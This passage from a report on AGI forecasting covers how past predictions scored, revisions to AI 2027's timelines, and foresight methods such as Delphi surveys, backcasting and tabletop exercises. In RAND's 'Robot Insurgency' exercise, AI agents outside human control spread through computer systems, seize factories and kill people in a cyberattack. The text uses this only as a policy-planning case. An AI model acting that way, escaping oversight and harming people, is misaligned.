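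Lifland and colleagues had allowed for some of this, warning in their update that self-reported uplift may be too high. The method that extrapolates from those reports gives the latest date in their table, so dropping it would make their forecast earlier. They say their modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their warning about self-reports does not address the point about experiment compute, because the 1.7 figure depends on METR's 80% figure.

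Finally, most of the evidence comes from one company. Google DeepMind caught up considerably in the autumn with Gemini 4, whereas companies with weaker internal models should be falling behind if AI assistance now determined who leads. Tadepalli interprets Google DeepMind's published research-automation results as closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The article also cautions that overall progress will probably be slower than growth in measures such as the amount of code or the number of experiments.

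An assessment like METR's, but conducted at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would be the most useful new evidence. If it also found progress at about twice the old rate, mainly because of AI and after accounting for experiment compute, the case for SAR in 2027 would be much stronger. A result near 1.4 times the old rate would favour the later dates.

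## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades across surveys, panels and trend models, so it helps to know which forecasters have been right about AI before. Many of their earlier predictions about test scores, revenue and products can now be checked.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a question that a named source can settle, a date, a probability and a scoring rule agreed in advance. For example, METR's published results can settle the question "Will METR measure an 80% time horizon of at least three hours for any AI model by the end of 2026?" The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a person who answers 50% to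 every question gets 0.25.

| Forecaster | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| B | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

METR published such a measurement on May 8, 2026, so B wins.

Under this rule, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming 100% to sound confident worsens the expected score to 0.30.

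The result of a single question is weak evidence of forecasting skill. If the true chance was 40%, A gave the correct probability and still lost. A useful record needs many questions, preferably unrelated ones.

Many published records also lack probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Few forecasters publish their misses like this. But a 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor depending on how bold the predictions were, and readers can't tell that without probabilities.

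### Test scores and revenue

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that over the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own forecasts for the LEAP panel, made in August 2025, were more aggressive than most but still too low. For example, on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

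Another group predicted the same benchmark almost exactly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people made predictions about AI for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
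| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

So "almost everyone" is too strong. Todd says the forecasts were too slow because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of them fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

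LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon went out of date even faster. In the survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the best measured horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

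The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's older estimate of the trend. A doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 7.5 hours, and Todd had forecast six hours. Panelists also started from an outdated figure, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened but METR had not yet measured it.

The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, or about nine months at the pace they expected for 2026. They allowed three or four years, so either they expected an abrupt slowdown or, more likely, they didn't check one answer against the other. Superforecasters said 2028, so they were less cautious than the experts on this question.

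Revenue has beaten nearly every forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Epoch AI traces part of the error in its survey to another outdated starting point. Respondents saw a total of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would at most triple, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, whereas it grew almost fivefold.

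The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. An unreleased OpenAI model solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified the proof. This was not a fluke, even though a median of 2054 allows for a much earlier solution, because AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had given a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. *2025 in AI predictions* also records a forecast that was too early. Aidan McLau, posting online, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one in 2025, which scores 0.36.

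Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Piper, however, found that language models surprised most experts and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy studied a Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes and found that entrants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

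### Dates that passed and effects that have not appeared

Company leaders have mostly erred in the other direction, expecting advances too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three of their predictions for 2025 as missed: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce. By August the site had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true. However, the site selects "the loudest" predictions, so its results don't show how accurate leaders are in general. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

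Altman's prediction also shows why the question has to be precise. The AI 2027 scenario similarly predicted that coding AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", and later graded its own prediction as fairly accurate. Two graders reached opposite verdicts on the same year because neither prediction named a test.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of this date. AI has since done mathematics at that level, but the forecast covers most disciplines and will probably fail unless progress in the next few months is extraordinary.

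Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd confirms that there have been none. Even people who underestimated AI's capabilities were right about the economy, while anyone who had known the 2026 test scores in advance might well have wrongly predicted an economic upheaval.

### How the authors of AI 2027 moved their dates

AI 2027, published in April 2025, depicts AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Its authors have publicly revised their forecasts since then, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* covers these revisions up to January 2026. The table gives median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The April 2026 dates are approximate because the authors reported a shift of about 1.5 years rather than exact dates.

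| When | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | GPT-5; errors in their model; METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; a new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
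| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New evidence from coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across all authors) | Same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In August 2025 Kokotajlo broadly agreed with the reasoning in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). On that reasoning, if time horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would need about four more years to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. By April 2026 that doubling time looked too long. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimate from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date for automated coding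 forward by about six months.

Newspapers made the first reversal look bigger than it was by comparing the authors' new medians with 2027, which had been their single most likely year. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still have a median of 2031, because the remaining probability is spread over decades. The authors had said they were uncertain, but naming a scenario after a year makes this mistake more likely.

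Moving a forecast later and then earlier does not by itself show that the forecaster is doing badly. Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now, so a good forecaster's revisions look unpredictable from the outside. By this standard Kokotajlo's earlier record is more suspicious, because his median moved earlier each time, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, 2030, 2029 and then 2027 by December 2022. The recent swing was also not limited to this group. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes many experts moving later during 2025 and then reversing within months. In the spring, a reply in the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had named good measurements of how much AI speeds up coding as evidence that would improve the forecast, and METR's assessment in November was evidence of a similar kind.

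Other evidence also suggests that the method is unstable. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the model moved its results by roughly three to five years, more because of rethinking the calculation than because of news about AI. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are even less stable. In August, the AI Futures Project found that this speedup was well behind the scenario, but in November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead. Some of that change may be real acceleration, but a swing this large within three months mostly shows how poorly anyone can measure the speedup, on which the forecast now depends.

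Mowshowitz argues instead that many people who moved their dates in November were making up for earlier failures to update. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their pace for months, so METR's report should not have been such a shock. If he is right, the forecasters updated too slowly before November rather than overreacting that month.

The forecasters' revisions look like honest responses to evidence, but their medians are far less precise than giving a month and year suggests. The 80% ranges that Lifland and colleagues published in August for the Automated Coder were more informative. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. A planner who used those ranges would have allowed for arrival in 2027 before METR's report appeared.

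The AI 2027 scenario has held up well. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July, and by August their range was 70–90%. Revenue exceeded the forecast, with Anthropic at around $65 billion in September 2026 against a predicted $38 billion for the largest company. The prediction that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026 appears to have failed. The forecasters were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they average, since the February figure was 65% when averaged across categories but 75% when averaged across individual predictions.

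### From test scores to AGI

In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so success at forecasting benchmarks gave little indication of whose AGI timelines to trust. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the scores matter.

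Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these charts matter much less than forecasters assume. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. For the best models on September 1, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes.

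The size of this gap is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and some of the tasks that staff gave to AI may have been impossible. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates only a two- or threefold difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work inside AI companies. He also estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, though he had expected them to be only four times as long. Together, his figures imply a 40- to 60-fold difference between easily checked programming and ordinary company work. Most benchmark tasks are easy to check, so forecasters who underestimated progress on them learned mainly that AI was improving fast at that kind of work.

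Forecasts of AGI itself will stay almost impossible to score for years. In a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 3%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0009 if he doesn't and 0.98 and 0.94 if he does, so either result will barely distinguish the two groups' accuracy.

### Correcting for a known bias

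A planner who knows that a panel has underestimated the pace of progress should move its dates earlier, but by less than the past errors suggest. Todd's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, largely come from the same mistake of doubting that the faster trend would last. Even ten misses with a shared cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd corrected this one by the end of 2025 and became more accurate, so adjusting Todd's later forecasts for it would correct the same mistake twice.

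Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to correct a model's forecast by the right amount. In April 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland distrusted the model and said 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked better than the model's date. Three months later he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, an even more advanced milestone, in 2027. That made both earlier dates look too late, and made it look as though he had corrected the model in the wrong direction.

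Todd's rule for company leaders, that six months means six to 18, could mean adding up to a year to the predicted time or multiplying it by up to three. Both give the same result for a six-month prediction, but they differ for longer ones. For Demis Hassabis's October forecast of AGI within two to three years, adding gives late 2028 to late 2030, while multiplying gives late 2028 to late 2035. The record of short-range predictions doesn't show which method is right.

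Widening a forecast is therefore safer than simply shifting it. Suppose a panel puts a milestone 12 years away, in 2038, and past progress has been twice as fast as the panel expected. Correcting fully for that bias moves the date to 2032. A planner unsure whether the bias will persist can give the original and corrected forecasts equal weight, which puts the median somewhere between them and keeps a real chance of both early and late arrival. The planner can then test the correction by applying it to questions that will settle within six months, scoring both the corrected and uncorrected forecasts, and giving more weight to whichever does better.

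## Building scenarios, consulting experts and rehearsing decisions

Planners who take both early and late arrival of AGI seriously have to prepare for several futures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the American research organisation RAND, recommends treating AGI the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Those planners may disagree about how likely the war is, but they prepare for it because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. The review adds that plans made for inconvenient scenarios are often useful in milder ones.

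To prepare in this way, planners need to notice changes early, gather expert judgement, describe the futures that could follow and practise decisions before they become urgent.

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change, which researchers call weak signals. It produces a short list of developments to watch, usually without probabilities. Zable and Verhulst (2026), in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, describe a scan of how AI is changing the use of public data. They brought 19 senior practitioners from governments, international bodies, companies and research institutes into two workshops, and worked in four steps:

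1. Participants named developments that they thought were new, neglected or important, without a list to start from.
2. They discussed what was driving each development and whether it would last.
3. They tested each one against their own experience and looked for counter-examples.
4. The organisers kept the developments that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution, then merged those that overlapped. Seven remained.

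One participant described a navigation app in Taiwan that displayed accurate countdowns for red lights, although the government had never released its traffic-light data. The company had worked out the timings from the movements of its users' vehicles. A law restricting access to government databases would not prevent this, so the example shows regulators a gap they might otherwise have missed.

The fourth step can throw away the most valuable findings, because the first sign of a large change may appear in only one place. Suppose one bank has stopped hiring junior analysts because AI does their work. No other participant has seen this, so the organisers would drop it as peculiar to that bank. They could instead keep a second list of unconfirmed signals and check it again six months later. Zable and Verhulst also warn that participants may defer to high-status colleagues or settle on whatever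 is worrying everyone at the time.

### Delphi surveys

A Delphi survey reduces deference by keeping answers anonymous. Experts fill in a questionnaire, the organisers show them the group's answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise their answers in another round. An expert who expects AGI in 2060 might read a good argument for 2035 without knowing whether it came from a Nobel laureate or a student. Traditional Delphi surveys aim for consensus, but a variant called the Policy Delphi aims to find out where experts disagree and why, which suits questions with no single correct answer.

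The largest Delphi study of AGI governance is the second of three phases of work by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. For the first phase, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) collected the views of 55 AGI experts and leaders, including Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, on 22 questions. Some gave interviews or written answers, and the researchers took the views of others from online statements. Those who replied could choose which questions to answer. The report is a good collection of arguments, but readers cannot use it to calculate what share of the 55 supports a given policy.

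The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi, which has no separate rounds. It was open from November 15 to December 31, 2023, and participants could return at any time to read comments and change their answers. The Millennium Project's website summary, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of governance. Its full report, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), lists 338 people and 41 requirements, and says that only 229 of those people answered anything. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men.

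Participants rated how effective each model of governance would be.

| Model | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, working with narrow AI systems that carry out the rules | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares its work with other international bodies | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few computing centres under international supervision | 42% |
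| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

The panel had no clear favourite, and these figures do not show which model is best. Two models scored 45% and 42% even though they are nearly opposites, since one disperses control over AGI and the other puts the chips under joint supervision. Even a random sample of 229 people would have a margin of error of more than six percentage points, and this sample was not random.

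The ratings of individual requirements are more informative. When asked about the design of a UN agency, 70% of participants rated the ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules 9 or 10 out of 10. Only 29% gave those scores to continuous auditing through software built into every AGI. The report's summary of recommendations includes the auditing software but not its rating, so a minister who read only the summary would not know how weak the support was. Participants also raised useful objections in their comments. One warned that somebody could trigger an off switch by mistake or use it to attack the system, and suggested switching off parts of an AGI instead.

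In the third phase, five authors each wrote a scenario set between now and 2035, with outcomes ranging from failure to success. The five include Ben Goertzel, who brought the term AGI into general use, and Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project. The study led to Glenn's appointment as chair of an expert panel that advised the United Nations on AGI.

The Policy Delphi on European AI governance was much smaller. In April 2024, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, for a total of 29 respondents. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

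The first questionnaire had 18 items. In eight of them, respondents rated both how likely and how desirable a development was, such as the creation of citizens' panels on AI. The ratings revealed a gap between what these experts wanted and what they expected, which an ordinary forecast would not have shown. The experts also broadly agreed that enforcement will do more than the wording or scope of the law to keep European AI regulation useful as technology changes. This challenges the EU's heavy reliance on wording that does not mention particular technologies.

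The study's percentages need careful interpretation because it had only 22 respondents. When asked about risks to democracy, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power and 46% about disinformation, a difference of two people.

Ojanen and colleagues also departed from the usual Delphi procedure by giving the second-round panel only general findings from the first round and letting new experts join. They did this to hear a wider range of views, but as a result they cannot tell whether reading other people's arguments changed anyone's mind. Being able to tell this is the main advantage of a Delphi over an ordinary survey.

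Unrepresentative panels are a problem for both studies. An organiser could reserve places for each group, keep inviting people until the places are full, and publish each group's answers separately so that readers can see whether industry and academic experts disagree. The RAND review argues that decision makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values, and that knowing this matters more than reaching a consensus.

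### Building and testing a set of scenarios

A scenario describes one possible future. Planners usually build several that differ in important ways, then check how their policies would do in each. In the simplest method, planners choose two major uncertainties outside their control, pick two outcomes for each, and combine them into four futures.

A labour ministry might choose the speed of AI progress and the number of organisations that control the best systems.

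| | A few companies control the best AI | Many developers have it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do most office work by 2029** | Employers across the country replace staff within months of one product release | Job losses are just as sudden, and no company can agree to slow them down |
| **AI can do it only after 2040** | Offices change gradually but come to depend on one or two suppliers, which can raise prices | Jobs disappear one occupation at a time, and each loss is small enough to ignore |

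The ministry then goes through its proposed policies and asks whether each would still do its job.

| Policy | Fast, few companies | Fast, many developers | Slow, few companies | Slow, many developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly survey of AI use and hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement with leading companies to give six months' notice of major releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Five-year retraining programme | No | No | Yes | Yes |
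| Payments that start when an occupation loses 5% of its jobs in a year | Only if the money lasts | Only if the money lasts | Yes | Yes |

The monthly survey is useful in every scenario and costs little, so the ministry should start it now. The retraining programme would produce its first graduates too late if AI advances quickly. It may still be worth running, but it should not be the only help the ministry offers.

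Suppose the country has four million office workers and pays $10,000 to each one who loses a job. If 2% lose their jobs in a year, the payments cost $0.8 billion. If 30% do, they cost $12 billion. A levy on office wages might comfortably cover the first amount, but in a fast future it would raise less money while claims rose 15-fold. If the ministry gets permission in advance to pay the claims from general taxation or borrowing, the policy can work in all four futures. Scenarios are often most useful for finding a flaw like this while there is still time to fix it.

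Two-by-two sets leave out every uncertainty except two. Other RAND researchers have proposed classifying AGI futures by three dimensions: how centralised ownership is, how large a role governance plays, and how fast AI improves once it nears human level. Two outcomes for each give eight futures, which is about as many as a ministry could discuss properly. The futures are also not equally likely, so a planner who gives each box in a two-by-two set a 25% chance without considering how the uncertainties affect each other is making an unintended forecast. For example, fast progress could itself concentrate control, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull away from its rivals.

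Scenario planners can also easily leave out futures they find uninteresting, such as one in which AI progress stalls. The RAND review mostly assumes that AI will keep improving and does not develop such a scenario. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", a long slump in progress, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Including the slump helps a government avoid spending heavily on a change that does not come.

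CFG drafted its scenarios internally and revised them after feedback from an independent group of experts. It also consulted other scenario projects, including AI 2027. This probably improved the work, but it also means that published scenarios can share assumptions. If three sets of scenarios include a fast takeoff, they do not necessarily represent three independent opinions.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

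Some groups put most of their effort into a single detailed story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over AI research. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

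Writing a story in this way forces the writers to make events fit together. To narrate October 2027, they have to say who controls the AI, what rival governments know and how many chips the AI needs, which they could avoid if they wrote only that "AI will speed up research". Others can also check the scenario's claims later, and the events of 2025 and 2026 have matched it fairly well.

A vivid scenario can feel more likely than it is. Suppose a scenario consists of ten developments, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If the author leaves two of them out, the chance rises to 17%, although the story is now less detailed and may well be less convincing. Readers tend to judge a story by its coherence, but each detail added to make it more coherent also makes it less probable.

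The title of AI 2027 added to this problem because newspapers treated the year as the authors' median. The authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, but they explained the difference from the title only in a footnote until November 2025, when they moved the explanation to the foreword. Scenario authors would do better to state their probability for the main event on the first page when they first publish.

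AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the race between companies and countries continues and one in which it slows down. This helps readers see that the outcome depends on decisions, but both endings start from roughly the same events, so neither shows what happens if AI progress is slow. The authors also planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which address this gap better than a second ending does because people who disagree with the premises can write from their own.

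AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, instead recommends a course of action, called Plan A, which its authors do not expect governments to follow. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The story's account of what happens once the plan is adopted is meant as a prediction.

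Under the authors' method, scenario scrutiny, anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds. If the story depends on an unlikely coincidence or includes side effects missing from the proposal, the policy is weaker than it looked. The authors believe that most AI policy proposals would fail this test, and that people rarely apply it because it might embarrass their own side.

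This is a demanding test, and few other groups have applied it to their own plans. But a story in which a plan succeeds is little evidence of how often the plan would fail, and a talented writer can write one for a bad plan. AI 2040 partly addresses this by comparing Plan A with four alternatives. Asking critics to write the most plausible story in which Plan A fails would be a harder test.

### Backcasting

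AI 2040 starts from an outcome that its authors want, and backcasting turns this approach into a procedure. Participants describe a future they want by a certain date, then work backwards to find what would have to happen first. RAND (2025) describes a June 2024 workshop in Washington, held with the Long Run Institute, where participants tried backcasting on the future of AI.

Suppose the labour ministry wants everyone who loses an office job to AI in 2034 to receive money within a month. The payment system would need a full trial in 2033. Building it takes two years, so parliament has to pass the law by 2031. Drafting and passing the law takes three years, so work must begin in 2028. The drafters need at least a year of data to decide how to tell whether AI caused a job loss, so data collection has to start in 2027. Collecting the data is therefore urgent, although it looks minor when people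 plan forwards from the present.

Backcasting can make a plan seem more achievable than it is, because every step is chosen to reach the wanted future. The ministry's plan takes seven years and fails completely if AI can do most office work by 2029, so the exercise is worth repeating with an early date. If the money must be ready in 2029, the ministry would have to adapt an existing payment system instead of building a new one. Participants may also want different futures, and backcasting cannot settle which one to aim for. Unions might want to keep the jobs, while employers might want to cut them and pay compensation.

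### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision makers in a fictional crisis. Organisers use it to find out what officials would argue about and what they would wish they had. RAND has run hundreds of such simulations about AGI.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They dealt with the crisis in two turns:

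- **Turn 1.** A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible.
- **Turn 2.** A week later, investigators find that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want.

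The participants' decisions depended mostly on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they thought it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action near Taiwan. If they thought it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week could undermine the right response a week later.

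Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might need to destroy infected machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

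These findings show what the participants wanted, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether it would work. RAND's analysts also had to interpret the discussions, since their notetakers recorded needs that participants only implied. Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four runs were current or former government principals or staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. RAND wanted a broad mix of people because the problem is so uncertain. That is reasonable for generating ideas, but such a group is a poor basis for predicting what a real committee would do.

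In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of another scenario in the series, Two Moonshots. Participants learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support. Participants' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

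European governments have taken part in similar exercises with more senior participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

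The officials spent much of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. A written policy might not have revealed that last problem, because few governments plan for being embarrassed by their own mistakes.

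An exercise's scenario limits what people can learn from it. RAND deliberately focused Robot Insurgency on the loss of control over AI, so participants unsurprisingly wanted ways to fight a rogue AI. RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of those capabilities, such as rapid identification of the attacker. If participants with that capability make no better decisions than those without it, the government should probably spend its money on something else.

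### Getting from exercises to decisions

The most common failure of foresight work is that no one acts on it. The Robot Insurgency report lists more exercises and analysis as next steps, and no agency is committed to building anything the participants asked for. According to RAND's review, decision makers have also long underused forecasts, partly because a forecast does not tell them what difference their own actions would make.

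The review recommends asking forecasters conditional questions. Suppose they give a 6% chance that an AI-enabled attack will shut down a region's electricity for a week before 2031. An official can't choose between responses from that number alone. If the forecasters also estimate that the chance would fall to 2% if power companies installed manual backups, the official can compare the four-point reduction with the cost of the backups. Officials can use scenarios and exercises to find actions worth asking about, then use forecasts to help choose between them.

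In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) propose P-FAGE (planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation), a procedure that includes action from the start. They wrote it for AI developers, who they say often list possible harms without doing anything about them. Their example is a plan by the US Department of Veterans Affairs to offer a chatbot to veterans waiting to see a mental health counsellor.

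1. **Planning.** The team decides who takes part, where the system's boundaries lie, which outcomes to consider, which methods to use and how it will respond to what it finds. It might include transgender veterans and social scientists, and it would treat the counselling service as part of the system along with the software.
2. **Foresight.** The team looks for possible effects. One is that heavy use of the chatbot becomes an excuse to cut appointments with human counsellors.
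3. **Action and governance.** The team acts to prevent the harm, for example by getting a commitment that the chatbot will not replace counsellors to save money. It also sets up ways to respond if harm occurs anyway. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it considers stopping the project.
4. **Evaluation.** The team checks whether it acted on what it learned and whether veterans' access to care changed.

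Katzman and colleagues do not judge the process by whether its predictions came true. If the team foresees cuts to counselling and prevents them, the process succeeded even though the prediction was wrong. This is sensible, but a team that worried about something that was never going to happen could claim the same success. To make such false claims harder, the team can record in advance how likely the outcome is if it acts and how likely it is if it doesn't. Over many projects, some teams will act and others won't, so people can check both kinds of forecast.

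Katzman and colleagues also suggest that when an AI product causes harm, regulators should examine whether its developer carried out all four steps, and hold the developer liable if it did not. This would give companies a reason to do the work properly, but it could also encourage them to produce paperwork for show, a risk Katzman and colleagues acknowledge. They also propose giving unions, community groups and AI workers legal means to challenge what companies report.

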